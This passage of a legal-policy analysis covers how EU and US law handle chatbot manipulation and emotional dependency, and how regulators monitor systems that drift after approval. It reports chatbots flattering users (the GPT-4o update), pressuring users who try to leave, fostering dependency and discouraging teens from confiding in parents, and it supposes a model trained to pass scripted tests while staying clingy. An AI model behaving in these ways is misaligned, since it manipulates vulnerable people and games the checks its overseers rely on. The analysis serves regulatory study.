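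The distortion must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. This test fits the bank chatbot that invents a midnight deadline, because the customer signs for a loan he would otherwise have refused. The test is harder to apply to emotional attachment, because a woman who gradually stops calling her sister may never decide to stop, and a regulator would struggle to identify when the chatbot changed her mind.

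The guidelines count psychological harm as well as physical and financial harm, and they include smaller harms that add up over time. One of their examples is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. So the Commission thinks the ban can cover dependency, at least when the consequences are severe.

Milder cases probably don't meet the threshold of significant harm. The "one more thing" reply in the goodbye experiments by De Freitas and colleagues is arguably manipulative, but an extra minute and a half of chat is not significant harm. A regulator would have to show that a year of such replies causes significant harm, and the long-term evidence is only observational.

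### Exploiting age, disability or hardship

Article 5 also bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again if it materially distorts behaviour and significant harm is likely. This ban fits dependency better because the regulator doesn't have to show a deceptive or manipulative technique or identify a particular decision. The Commission's guidelines warn that chatbots that simulate human emotion with children can foster unhealthy attachment and distort their understanding of real relationships.

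For adults, the outcome depends on what makes them vulnerable. Under the guidelines, a temporary hardship such as over-indebtedness can count as an economic situation, so the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities can clearly apply to the bank's debt chatbot. The guidelines exclude loneliness because anyone can be lonely, though exploiting it might still break the ban on manipulation. The exclusion is understandable, but it leaves lonely adults, the likely customers of companion apps, to rely on the ban that is harder to apply.

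### Therapy, and reading emotions at school

Some good therapy could look like manipulation to a regulator. A therapist may distract a patient from chronic pain or steer a frightened patient towards what she avoids. The Act's preamble therefore says that the two bans should not affect medical treatment, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease, if it follows the applicable law and medical standards, for example on explicit consent.

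This allowance is much narrower than Colorado's health exemption because it covers the treatment, not the hospital. So a hospital that calls its comforting chatbot "wellness support" would struggle to defend a manipulative message as medical treatment.

A third ban in Article 5 covers AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The guidelines confine the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. It would therefore stop a school's AI tutor from detecting sadness in a pupil's voice, but not in what she types. The guidelines also limit the medical exception to certified medical devices used for treatment, so software that screens pupils for depression doesn't qualify merely because depression is an illness.

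The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition protects employees and pupils but not customers. A bank may not monitor its call-centre staff for signs of anger, but it may analyse a caller's voice for stress if it tells the caller. From December 2027, that kind of system will also be subject to the Act's duties for high-risk AI. A bank that wanted to manipulate people would probably find a caller's stress more useful to know about than an employee's anger.

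Schools therefore face a much stricter rule on detecting students' feelings than on encouraging them. The clingy maths tutor could avoid the emotion ban by working in text. Only the ban on exploiting children's age could then stop it, and to enforce that ban a regulator would have to prove that significant harm was likely.

### Products that safety law already covers

The AI Act has something like a product-level exemption in Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product.

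For products in Section A of the annex, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the Act's high-risk duties apply directly, alongside the sector's own rules. These duties include risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. For products in Section B, such as cars, aircraft and trains, the Act leaves those duties to sector law, and the Commission has to work equivalent requirements into it.

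Section B status may also exempt a product from the Act's ban on manipulation. As amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 2(2) provides that for high-risk systems in Section B products "only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 shall apply", with some further provisions on supervised testing once sector law has been updated to match the Act. That list omits Article 5, which contains the ban, and Article 50, which requires providers to tell people that they are talking to AI unless that is obvious.

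On a literal reading, then, a manipulative high-risk system in a Section B product breaks no rule in the AI Act. The drafting history supports this reading, because lawmakers rewrote the sentence in 2026 and lengthened the list but still left out both articles. The new preamble also describes Section B systems as "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the Act.

The literal reading arguably makes little sense. Sector laws will take over the requirements for high-risk systems but not the ban on manipulation, so nothing would replace the ban. The EU would prohibit a practice because it violates fundamental rights but permit it in machines that can kill people. A court could avoid this result by reading "only" as limiting which high-risk rules apply, which would leave the prohibitions in force. The literal reading still seems closer to the text, and a manufacturer's lawyers could defend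 it.

This currently matters little because few chatbots are safety components. A voice assistant that keeps a driver company isn't high-risk, since the Omnibus specifies that AI used solely for user assistance or convenience is not a safety component. It therefore falls outside Article 2(2) and is subject to the ban. The sentence would matter much more if Section B contained medical devices.

### How medical devices stayed in Section A

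The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 to delay and simplify parts of the AI Act. In March 2026 the Parliament backed moving every law in Section A to Section B. On 7 May, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed to move only machinery, so medical devices stayed in Section A.

The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a final vote of 423 to 57 on 16 June, with 174 abstentions. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 27 July as the date the law came into force. The duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists separately, such as credit scoring and school admissions, and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The general start date was originally August 2026.

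The delay did not affect the rules most relevant to chatbots. The bans on manipulation and exploitation were already in force, and according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by the law firm Cobalt, the transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026 as planned.

The table shows what depends on a product's place in Annex I, taking Article 2(2) literally.

| AI system | High-risk duties | Bans and AI disclosure |
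|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot that needs outside assessment as a medical device | Apply directly from August 2028 | Apply |
| The same chatbot, had the Parliament's March position become law | Only through device law | Would not apply |
| AI safety component in a machine that needs outside assessment | Only through machinery law, by August 2028 | Do not apply |
| Chatty assistant in a car, with no safety function | None | Apply |
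| Hospital companion with no medical purpose | None | Apply |

The second row would have been a strange result, because a company could have exempted its chatbot from the ban on manipulation by getting it certified as a treatment for depression.

Lawmakers also amended Article 5 itself but left its wording on manipulation unchanged. They added bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material, and both have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The new bans also cover a system that wasn't built for the purpose if the forbidden output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A ban on fostering dependence could work in the same way, without requiring proof of the designers' intent.

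### Should device law replace the high-risk duties?

Device makers wanted Section B because EU device law already requires them to manage risks, run a quality system, produce clinical evidence and, for riskier products, pass an outside assessment. A second set of requirements would probably lengthen the wait for assessment, and patients can't use the device until it's done.

Supporters of keeping medical devices in Section A argue that device law addresses different risks from the AI Act. The Omnibus preamble supports their argument by listing the rules the AI Act adds on bias, unpredictable model behaviour, attacks by third parties and lack of transparency. A device can pass a clinical trial with good average results and still work badly for a group that the trial barely included. A move to Section B would also have left patients dependent on rules that the Commission had yet to write.

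The dispute matters less for dependency than it seems. The AI Act's risk-management duty covers foreseeable risks to health, so the maker of a therapy chatbot would probably have to consider whether patients can stop using it. But device law has its own risk-management duty, which a careful assessor could apply in the same way. Patients would therefore have lost little protection against dependency without the AI Act's high-risk duties. They would have lost more without its bans and disclosure duty. Device law doesn't contain these, so the usual complaint about duplication doesn't apply to those rules.

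The final text handles duplication better than either section does. Under a new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit particular high-risk duties for Section A products where sector law gives equivalent or higher protection, as long as overall protection doesn't fall. It must specify the systems and duties by 2 August 2027. This is close to making the comparison $A \setminus S$ one duty at a time. It is stricter than Korea's list of exempt sectors, because the law itself sets the standard of equivalence for each duty. The Commission can't use this power to limit the bans or the disclosure duty.

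Medical devices could still move to Section B, because the Commission proposed that transfer in December 2025 as part of a separate reform of device law. If lawmakers adopt the transfer, adding Articles 5 and 50 to the list in Article 2(2) would preserve both protections without making manufacturers repeat any tests.

### Companion apps and the intended-purpose test

EU device law has the same weakness as the FDA's rules. Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating or monitoring a disease, and the manufacturer's labels, instructions and advertising largely determine that purpose. The device regulation's preamble excludes software for lifestyle and well-being. So the start-up can keep its companion app out of device law by promising companionship rather than treatment.

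If the start-up does promise treatment, stricter rules apply. EU guidance puts software that assesses a patient's depression and adjusts her therapy by itself in the highest risk class, which requires an outside assessment. Such software is then automatically subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties.

Under European law, an app that makes no medical claims still has to disclose that it is AI, and the bans on manipulation and exploitation still cover it. The United States has no general federal AI law to apply when device law doesn't, so an equivalent American app is subject only to consumer law and whatever laws its users' states have passed.

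### What banks are excused from

The AI Act has a limited deemed-compliance rule for banks. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out the relevant articles. A bank that develops a high-risk system meets most of the duty to have a quality-management system by following EU rules on banks' internal governance. The bank must still manage the system's risks, monitor the system after release and report serious incidents. A bank that only uses a high-risk system meets its duty to monitor the system by following the same governance rules. Banks may also keep their AI records with their other regulatory files.

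Unlike Colorado's blanket rule for insurers, the EU rule exempts banks only from certain duties and specifies which older rules apply instead. It covers only high-risk systems, which for banks mainly means credit scoring, so it doesn't affect the bans or disclosure duties and doesn't apply to the debt chatbot.

In November 2025 the European Banking Authority, an EU agency that writes standards for bank supervisors, published a comparison of the AI Act with banking and payments law. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. These findings are reassuring about credit scoring, the subject of the comparison. But the agency started from the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and looked for their counterparts in banking law, so it did not examine banks' conversations with their customers. A supervisor that wanted to know whether banking law prevents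 manipulation would have to start from Article 5 of the AI Act.

EU financial law includes some useful duties of its own. Investment firms must act in their clients' best interests. Under the new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules began to apply in November 2026, lenders must act honestly and fairly and take account of borrowers' rights and interests. US federal law has no equivalent duty for lenders. Since June 2026, EU customers buying financial services remotely have also had a right to reach a human when the firm uses a tool such as a chatbot. That right could help a customer who feels pressured by the debt chatbot, but it would do little for one who likes talking to it.

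### Consumer law on unfair practices

Consumer law covers much of the manipulation that falls below the AI Act's harm threshold. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive practices by traders. The practice doesn't have to cause significant harm, only be likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a product that they would not otherwise have taken. Commission guidance from 2021 counts continuing to use a service as such a decision, so pressuring someone who is trying to leave a chat might qualify.

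The directive also has a blacklist of practices that are always unfair. One entry bans false claims that an offer will last only a very short time, which covers the chatbot's midnight deadline. Another bans sellers from telling a customer that the seller's job or livelihood is at risk if the customer doesn't buy. A chatbot that says it will be lonely if the customer cancels uses the same kind of pressure, but it has no job or livelihood, so a regulator would have to argue the case under the general rules.

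The directive applies to banks, and its clause on financial services lets national governments set stricter rules for them. Public schools are a bigger problem, because the directive covers traders dealing with consumers, and a school that gives pupils a free AI tutor probably isn't a trader. The company that supplies the tutor is a trader, but its customer is the school, not the pupils.

### The Digital Fairness Act

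On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), its central rule would bar traders from designing or running an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or that otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour. The ban would cover every trader with an online interface, whereas a similar ban in the EU's Digital Services Act covers only online platforms and leaves out practices that consumer or data protection law already governs.

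The rule does not require significant harm, so a companion app could break it by pleading with users to stay, provided that a chat counts as an interface, which seems likely.

The proposal also changes who counts as vulnerable. The 2005 wording refers to infirmity, age and credulity. The proposal adds misfortunes or circumstances grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment, so it could cover a recent widow. The Commission would be able to enforce the rules itself in large cross-border cases and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. National governments could still set stricter rules for financial services.

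The proposal looks weaker on attachment. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the term "addictive design" had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text. But one of the main remedies is to let users disable features such as endless scrolling, as reported in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on a leaked draft, describes rules that would also cover AI systems that simulate personal relationships to prolong use. Lawmakers may still change that part, which matters most for companion apps.

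Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. Although she advises European Digital Rights, a network that campaigns on these issues, her objection is especially sound for chatbots. An off switch helps people who resent a feature, but in the goodbye experiments people didn't resent the most effective message. Someone who has come to rely on a chatbot's affection is also the least likely to turn it off. Having such features off by default would help more.

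Advertising is another weak point. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, Goutbeek argues that advertising gives AI companies the same incentives that degraded social media, in a product that many people use for emotional support. OpenAI decided in January 2026 to put advertisements on ChatGPT. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the option preferred in the Commission's own impact assessment included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on advertising covers only minors and sensitive data. A chatbot could still target advertisements at a man who had revealed that his business was failing, unless the general ban on manipulation prevented it.

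The Parliament and the Council haven't yet taken positions on the proposal, and its rules would apply only a year after the law enters into force. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome much of the proposal in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, but see unresolved questions about its scope and coherence.

### A European rule on emotional dependency for minors

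The most direct European rule on dependency is in another proposal, the KIDS Act of 17 September 2026. Roeingh (2026) observes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the AI Act's drafters didn't have relationships with chatbots in mind. Article 14 of the KIDS Act would require providers to avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". It would cover companion and general chatbots that minors can use.

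The rule would depend on whether minors can use a chatbot, regardless of who runs it, so it would probably cover the hospital's and the school's chatbots as well as the start-up's. Article 14's test also improves on Colorado's because it would consider the design's likely effect on a child rather than whether a response simulates dependence. A chatbot that never mentions its own feelings could fail the European test by being always available and agreeable.

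That breadth makes the test harder to apply. Roeingh points out that the proposal doesn't ban emotional engagement, so providers would have to predict where comfort turns into reliance, and the same design may affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently. He also notes that the proposal doesn't expressly address how developers train models, although much of a chatbot's agreeableness comes from training.

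The proposal would also stop chatbots from using a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where safety requires it. The exception is necessary because a chatbot without access to a child's mention of suicide the night before is dangerous. The rule may achieve less than its drafters hope if memory affects children as little as it affected the adults in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues.

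Very small and small companies would not have to monitor their chatbots after release, so the start-up and a small supplier of school software might be exempt. Article 14 does not protect adults, so the widow who talks to her bank's chatbot every night would still have to rely on the AI Act's ban, under which her loneliness is not a vulnerability.

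## Who checks a system whose behaviour changes after it is approved?

In most cases, only the developer checks the system after approval. Regulators of medical devices and banks have tools for checking software already in use, and EU law has similar ones, but these tools mostly track whether the software is still accurate. A chatbot can become more flattering or harder to leave without becoming less accurate. Most of the tools also don't apply to a chatbot like the hospital's companion.

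### Three causes of drift

The most familiar cause of such changes is a vendor update. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model, and the chatbot began praising almost any idea users suggested. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), it also supported delusions. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after releasing it, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the withdrawn version as "overly flattering or agreeable".

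OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* reports that, before the update's release, offline tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no release test measured flattery. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of the release process. After the rollback, the company began adding tests for flattery.

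The trial users liked the flattering version, so a hospital that monitored only patient satisfaction might have recorded the update as an improvement. ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year, as the software developer Willison notes in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. A school that tested the chatbot once at the start of that year would have known little about the version its pupils were using by the end.

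Behaviour can also change because the users or the data change. If the hospital starts offering its chatbot to teenagers, the chatbot's typical conversation will be different the next day, even though nobody has changed the software. The same could happen to the bank's debt chatbot in a recession, when more customers are desperate.

The third cause is the conversation itself. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on 26 August, that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. The chatbot might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline at first, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) adds that ChatGPT's ability to refer to past conversations makes it even harder to keep safeguards consistent. A test that consists of short conversations will miss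 this drift, even though the people most at risk of dependency are the ones who have long conversations.

### Do newer models still have the problem?

OpenAI's figures suggest the problem has shrunk but hasn't gone away. In October 2025 the company updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of test responses that met OpenAI's standard rose from 50% to 97% for emotional dependency and from 77% to 91% for suicide. The updated model was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. OpenAI chose hard cases for these tests, so the 50% doesn't mean half of responses in ordinary conversations fell short of the standard.

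These figures also show how much ChatGPT's default model changed in seven weeks, since OpenAI compared the version from 15 August with the one from 3 October. The model improved this time, but if it had got worse, a customer who had tested the August version would have been just as wrong about the October one.

For GPT-5.5 Instant, a later default model, OpenAI tested short summaries that give the model safety-relevant context. Safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI still describes recognising risks that become clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge. It has also built tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. OpenAI writes these tests, decides what counts as a good response and chooses what to publish. A hospital that builds on one of its models therefore depends on OpenAI's judgement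 unless it runs its own tests.

### Change plans and monitoring for medical devices

The FDA's main tool for updates is the "predetermined change control plan". The agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a manufacturer describe the changes it expects to make, how it will develop, test and release them, and what effect they will have. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application each time. Healthcare Dive reports that the changes must stay within the device's intended use and that the FDA has authorised plans under all three of its main review routes.

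Suppose the FDA authorises a therapy chatbot with a plan that lets the manufacturer replace the underlying language model. Under the plan, the new model must reduce depression scores as much as the old one and recognise suicidal messages as reliably. The manufacturer installs a model that passes both tests but flatters patients far more. Because the manufacturer has followed the plan, it can release the update without further review. The FDA could prevent this by requiring the plan to include a test for flattery or dependence, but it would have to foresee the problem before authorising the device.

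A change plan does not address drift that happens without an update. The FDA (2025) recommends in draft guidance that manufacturers also have a plan for monitoring performance after release, because changes in input data can create risks that are hard to notice. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that manufacturers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how a device will behave in a changing clinic. It asks what should trigger closer evaluation and how users' interactions with a device affect its performance over time. The second question comes close to the problem of long conversations, but none of the questions mentions dependency, and the consultation imposes no duties.

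Mondaq's *The AI Chatbot Is In* reports that FDA speakers proposed change plans and monitoring plans for generative AI at the November 2025 meeting on mental health devices. If the FDA adds overuse tracking to these plans, as its advisers want, it will have the best sectoral check on dependency in the United States, though only for medical devices. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency's August 2026 discussion paper still treats monitoring after release as an open question.

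### US bank guidance leaves out generative AI

Bank supervisors have expected banks to keep checking their models since at least 2011. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency replaced the 2011 guidance. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank normally validates a model before first use, then compares its outputs with what happens and considers adjusting or rebuilding the model if performance falls too far. This comparison should reveal, for example, that 4% of borrowers defaulted when a credit model predicted 2%.

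The revised guidance doesn't cover the bank's debt chatbot, because a footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance wouldn't help much even without the footnote. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a customer's growing attachment to a chatbot would hardly count. It is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

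Despite the exclusion, banks must still manage the risks of generative AI under the supervisory expectations that apply to everything they do, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. The agencies plan to ask for public input on the subject.

The OCC has since gone further with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners issued on 4 November. The agency uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and includes customer service among the uses, so an examiner could apply it to the debt chatbot.

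Under the OCC framework, as summarised in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may reassess a system after a material change, and its monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. Monitoring for rare events matters for dependency because a few people who talk to a chatbot for five hours a day barely affect the average. But the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

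Bank examiners also began asking about AI during routine examinations in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now have suggested questions, documents and risk tiers from their umbrella group. An examiner could use any of this to ask how a bank would notice that an update had made its chatbot more flattering, but so far nothing requires examiners to ask or banks to have an answer.

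### Monitoring in the EU

The EU AI Act's checks after release are stronger on paper because they are binding. The provider of a high-risk system will have to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, check that it still meets the Act's requirements, and report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. The system needs a new assessment if the provider makes a "substantial modification", which is a change the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes to a learning system that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count, so the rule works much like an FDA change plan.

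These duties haven't started yet, but EU device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products. If the maker of a therapy chatbot had identified dependency as a risk, it would need to watch for it. Otherwise, incident reports would be unlikely to reveal the problem, because someone who slowly stops seeing friends may never have an event that anyone would report.

The hospital's companion isn't a high-risk system, so its provider has none of these monitoring duties. The Act's ban on manipulation covers every version of the chatbot, but a regulator would probably learn about an update only from a complaint.

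The Act also requires companies that sell general-purpose models to give up-to-date documentation to the businesses that build on them. The documentation must include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses and training data. The start-up would therefore learn what its supplier's new model was for, but not necessarily that it was warmer than the old one.

### What would a dependency measure track?

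A useful measure would have to cover the chatbot's behaviour and the effect on its users, because either can change without the other. One version, which borrows from the experiments on goodbyes and warmth, could look like this:

| What to track | How to measure it | Drift it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to users who say goodbye | Simulated users try to leave several hundred scripted conversations | Updates |
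| Agreement with hopeless or false statements | The simulated user makes the same statement at message 5 and at message 100 | Updates and long conversations |
| Very heavy use | The share of users who talk for more than an hour a day, not the average time | Updates and changes in who uses it |
| Dependence and contact with other people | A short questionnaire after one month and again after three | All three, but slowly |

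The provider would record these figures at approval, repeat the scripted tests before every update, and investigate any figure that worsened by more than a set amount. If the figure in the third row rose, the provider would have reason to check the fourth.

The two kinds of measurement need very different numbers of people. To detect a change in a proportion from $p_1$ to $p_2$, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm, a provider needs roughly this many observations of each version:

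$$n \approx 7.84 \cdot \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

If an update raised the share of clingy goodbyes from 5% to 15%, the provider could detect it with about 140 scripted conversations per version, which it could run overnight without reading any patient's messages. Detecting a 50% increase in the share of dependent users, from 2% to 3%, would take about 3,800 users on each version. Few hospitals discharge that many patients to a chatbot. The supplier serves many hospitals and might have enough users, so it makes more sense to require the supplier to measure effects on users and the hospital to ask for the results.

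A developer could train its model to pass the scripted goodbye tests but stay clingy in other ways, so testers would have to keep changing the scripts. Questionnaires about loneliness produce sensitive data, and the most attached users may not answer them honestly.

### Notices and reports under the AI laws

From January 2027, Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 requires developers to notify the organisations that use their systems of any "material update". New versions and changes to model parameters or default settings count if the developer knows or reasonably should know that they are likely to materially affect outputs or performance in a way relevant to the intended use. Routine maintenance and minor bug fixes don't count.

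This duty is useful but modest. The notice must come "within a reasonable time", which could be after the update is live. The organisation that receives it does not have to test the system again. The law also does not require notice when behaviour drifts without a change by the developer. A developer whose tests looked good could argue that it had no reason to expect a material effect. OpenAI might have argued this about its flattering update, though its expert testers' doubts would be evidence against that argument.

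Like the law's other duties, this duty doesn't cover companion chatbots, and the health exemption removes it for software that a business associate supplies to a hospital. If the hospital wants notice of updates, it has to negotiate for it in its contract.

The chatbot laws require protocols and reports instead. Colorado operators will report each year on their suicide protocols. California's SB 243 requires operators to report, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number could reveal a change in a chatbot's behaviour. If referrals halved after an update while the number of users stayed the same, either fewer users were suicidal or the chatbot had become worse at detecting suicidal users, and a regulator would have good reason to investigate. But operators report the figure only once a year, and neither state requires a similar count for dependency.

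### Are exempt systems watched more closely?

Whether an exempt system gets closer checks depends mostly on whether the sector's regulators supervise the software or only the organisation that uses it.

| System | Exemption in Colorado | Checks after an update |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's credit-scoring model | Excused only from duplicate notices | The bank's own monitoring of accuracy, and the developer's notice of material updates |
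| Therapy chatbot authorised as a medical device (none exists yet) | Exempt from Senate Bill 26-189 | The tests in its FDA change plan |
| Bank's debt chatbot | Probably excluded from the chatbot law | Whatever the bank chooses, and an examiner's questions if one asks |
| Hospital's companion chatbot | Excluded from the chatbot law | None specific to the chatbot |
| Start-up's companion app | None | A yearly report on its suicide protocol |

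An authorised therapy chatbot would face closer checks than the start-up's app, so it is fair to say that such products are already supervised, at least for safety and effectiveness. That is not true of the hospital's companion. Health regulators supervise the hospital, but none of them would have to know that the companion's supplier had replaced the model in June. The hospital's patients have less protection than the app's users, who have only the weak check of the start-up's yearly report.

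A school's homework tool could lose its exclusion under Colorado's draft rules after a bad update, so the school or its supplier has a reason to test each new version, even though no law requires it. A hospital does not have this reason to test its chatbot, because no update can end its exemption.

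## Can consumer protection and liability law fill the gap?

Consumer protection and liability law fill part of the gap, mostly for people whose harm is serious and easy to see. A hospital or bank that is exempt from a chatbot law can still face a consumer-protection case or a lawsuit from someone it has injured. But hospitals, banks and schools are harder to sue than start-ups, and these laws are usually enforced only after somebody has been hurt.

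### What an exemption leaves in place

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 expressly preserves existing remedies, and a chatbot excluded from the state's chatbot law is excluded only from that statute. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a comment from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, says, "No law has an AI exemption." That is roughly correct, although several older statutes have their own exemptions.

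The general laws that matter most are consumer protection, product liability, negligence and malpractice. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and every state has a similar statute that its attorney general can enforce. Product liability lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product, often without proving that the maker was careless. A design can be defective if a safer one was feasible and would have avoided the injury. A negligence claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused damage. Malpractice is negligence by a professional, and courts judge it by what a competent member of the profession would have done.

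Suppose the hospital's companion chatbot tells a discharged patient every night that it will be lonely without her, and she stops seeing her friends. The attorney general could call the claim of loneliness deceptive. She could sue the chatbot's supplier over its design and the hospital for giving it to her without checking on her. If her psychologist recommended the chatbot and ignored the signs of dependence, she might also have a malpractice claim.

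The exemption can still weaken her case. In many states, a claimant can use the breach of a safety statute as evidence, or even proof, of negligence. A child who uses the start-up's app might rely on a breach of Colorado's duty to take measures against simulated dependence, but a child who uses the hospital's chatbot couldn't, because the hospital never had that duty.

### State lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI

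| Case | Main claims | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Families against Character.AI, from October 2024 | Wrongful death, defective design, negligence | Settled in January 2026 for undisclosed sums |
| Kentucky against Character.AI's maker and founders, January 2026 | Unfair and deceptive practices, breach of data law | Unresolved when the company filed for bankruptcy in October |
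| Florida against OpenAI and Sam Altman, June 2026 | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance | Pending |
| Eight states against OpenAI, October 2026 | Breach of state consumer-protection laws | Pending |

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that the company made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change the product. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents or friends what they have told the chatbot, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying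 it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

These allegations describe manipulation and dependency fairly closely, but much of the legal case concerns OpenAI's statements about safety. OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children, and it launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate that version. The deception theory could work against a hospital that advertised its companion as safe and clinically tested, but it would work less well against one that only sent patients a link.

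Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI was the first by a state against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). The state argues that the service's human-like design and weak safeguards harmed minors. In its complaint, quoted in The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*, the state calls the product "dangerous technology" that manipulates its users. Although the case is about manipulation, Kentucky relies partly on a privacy law, its data protection act.

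Florida's complaint is broader, with ten counts, and the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). No court has ruled in any of these suits that a chatbot's warmth is unlawful.

The best evidence that consumer law can change a product's design comes from social media. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram, ending a trial over teenage addiction and settling claims by nearly every state. But the agreement came about three years after 42 attorneys general joined the litigation in 2023, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

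### What the family suits decided

In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide, sued Character.AI. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally dependent and sexual relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

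More families sued, including one from Colorado. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the company settled the cases for an undisclosed amount. The settlements presumably helped the families, but no jury decided whether the design had caused a death, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling on what counts as a product. A patient who sues over a hospital's chatbot can cite that ruling, but another judge is free to disagree with it.

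### No hospital, bank or school is a defendant

The defendants in all these cases are technology companies and their founders or executives. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) lists twelve technology companies that received an earlier letter from 44 attorneys general warning about sexual conversations with children. None of the twelve runs a hospital, a bank or a school system.

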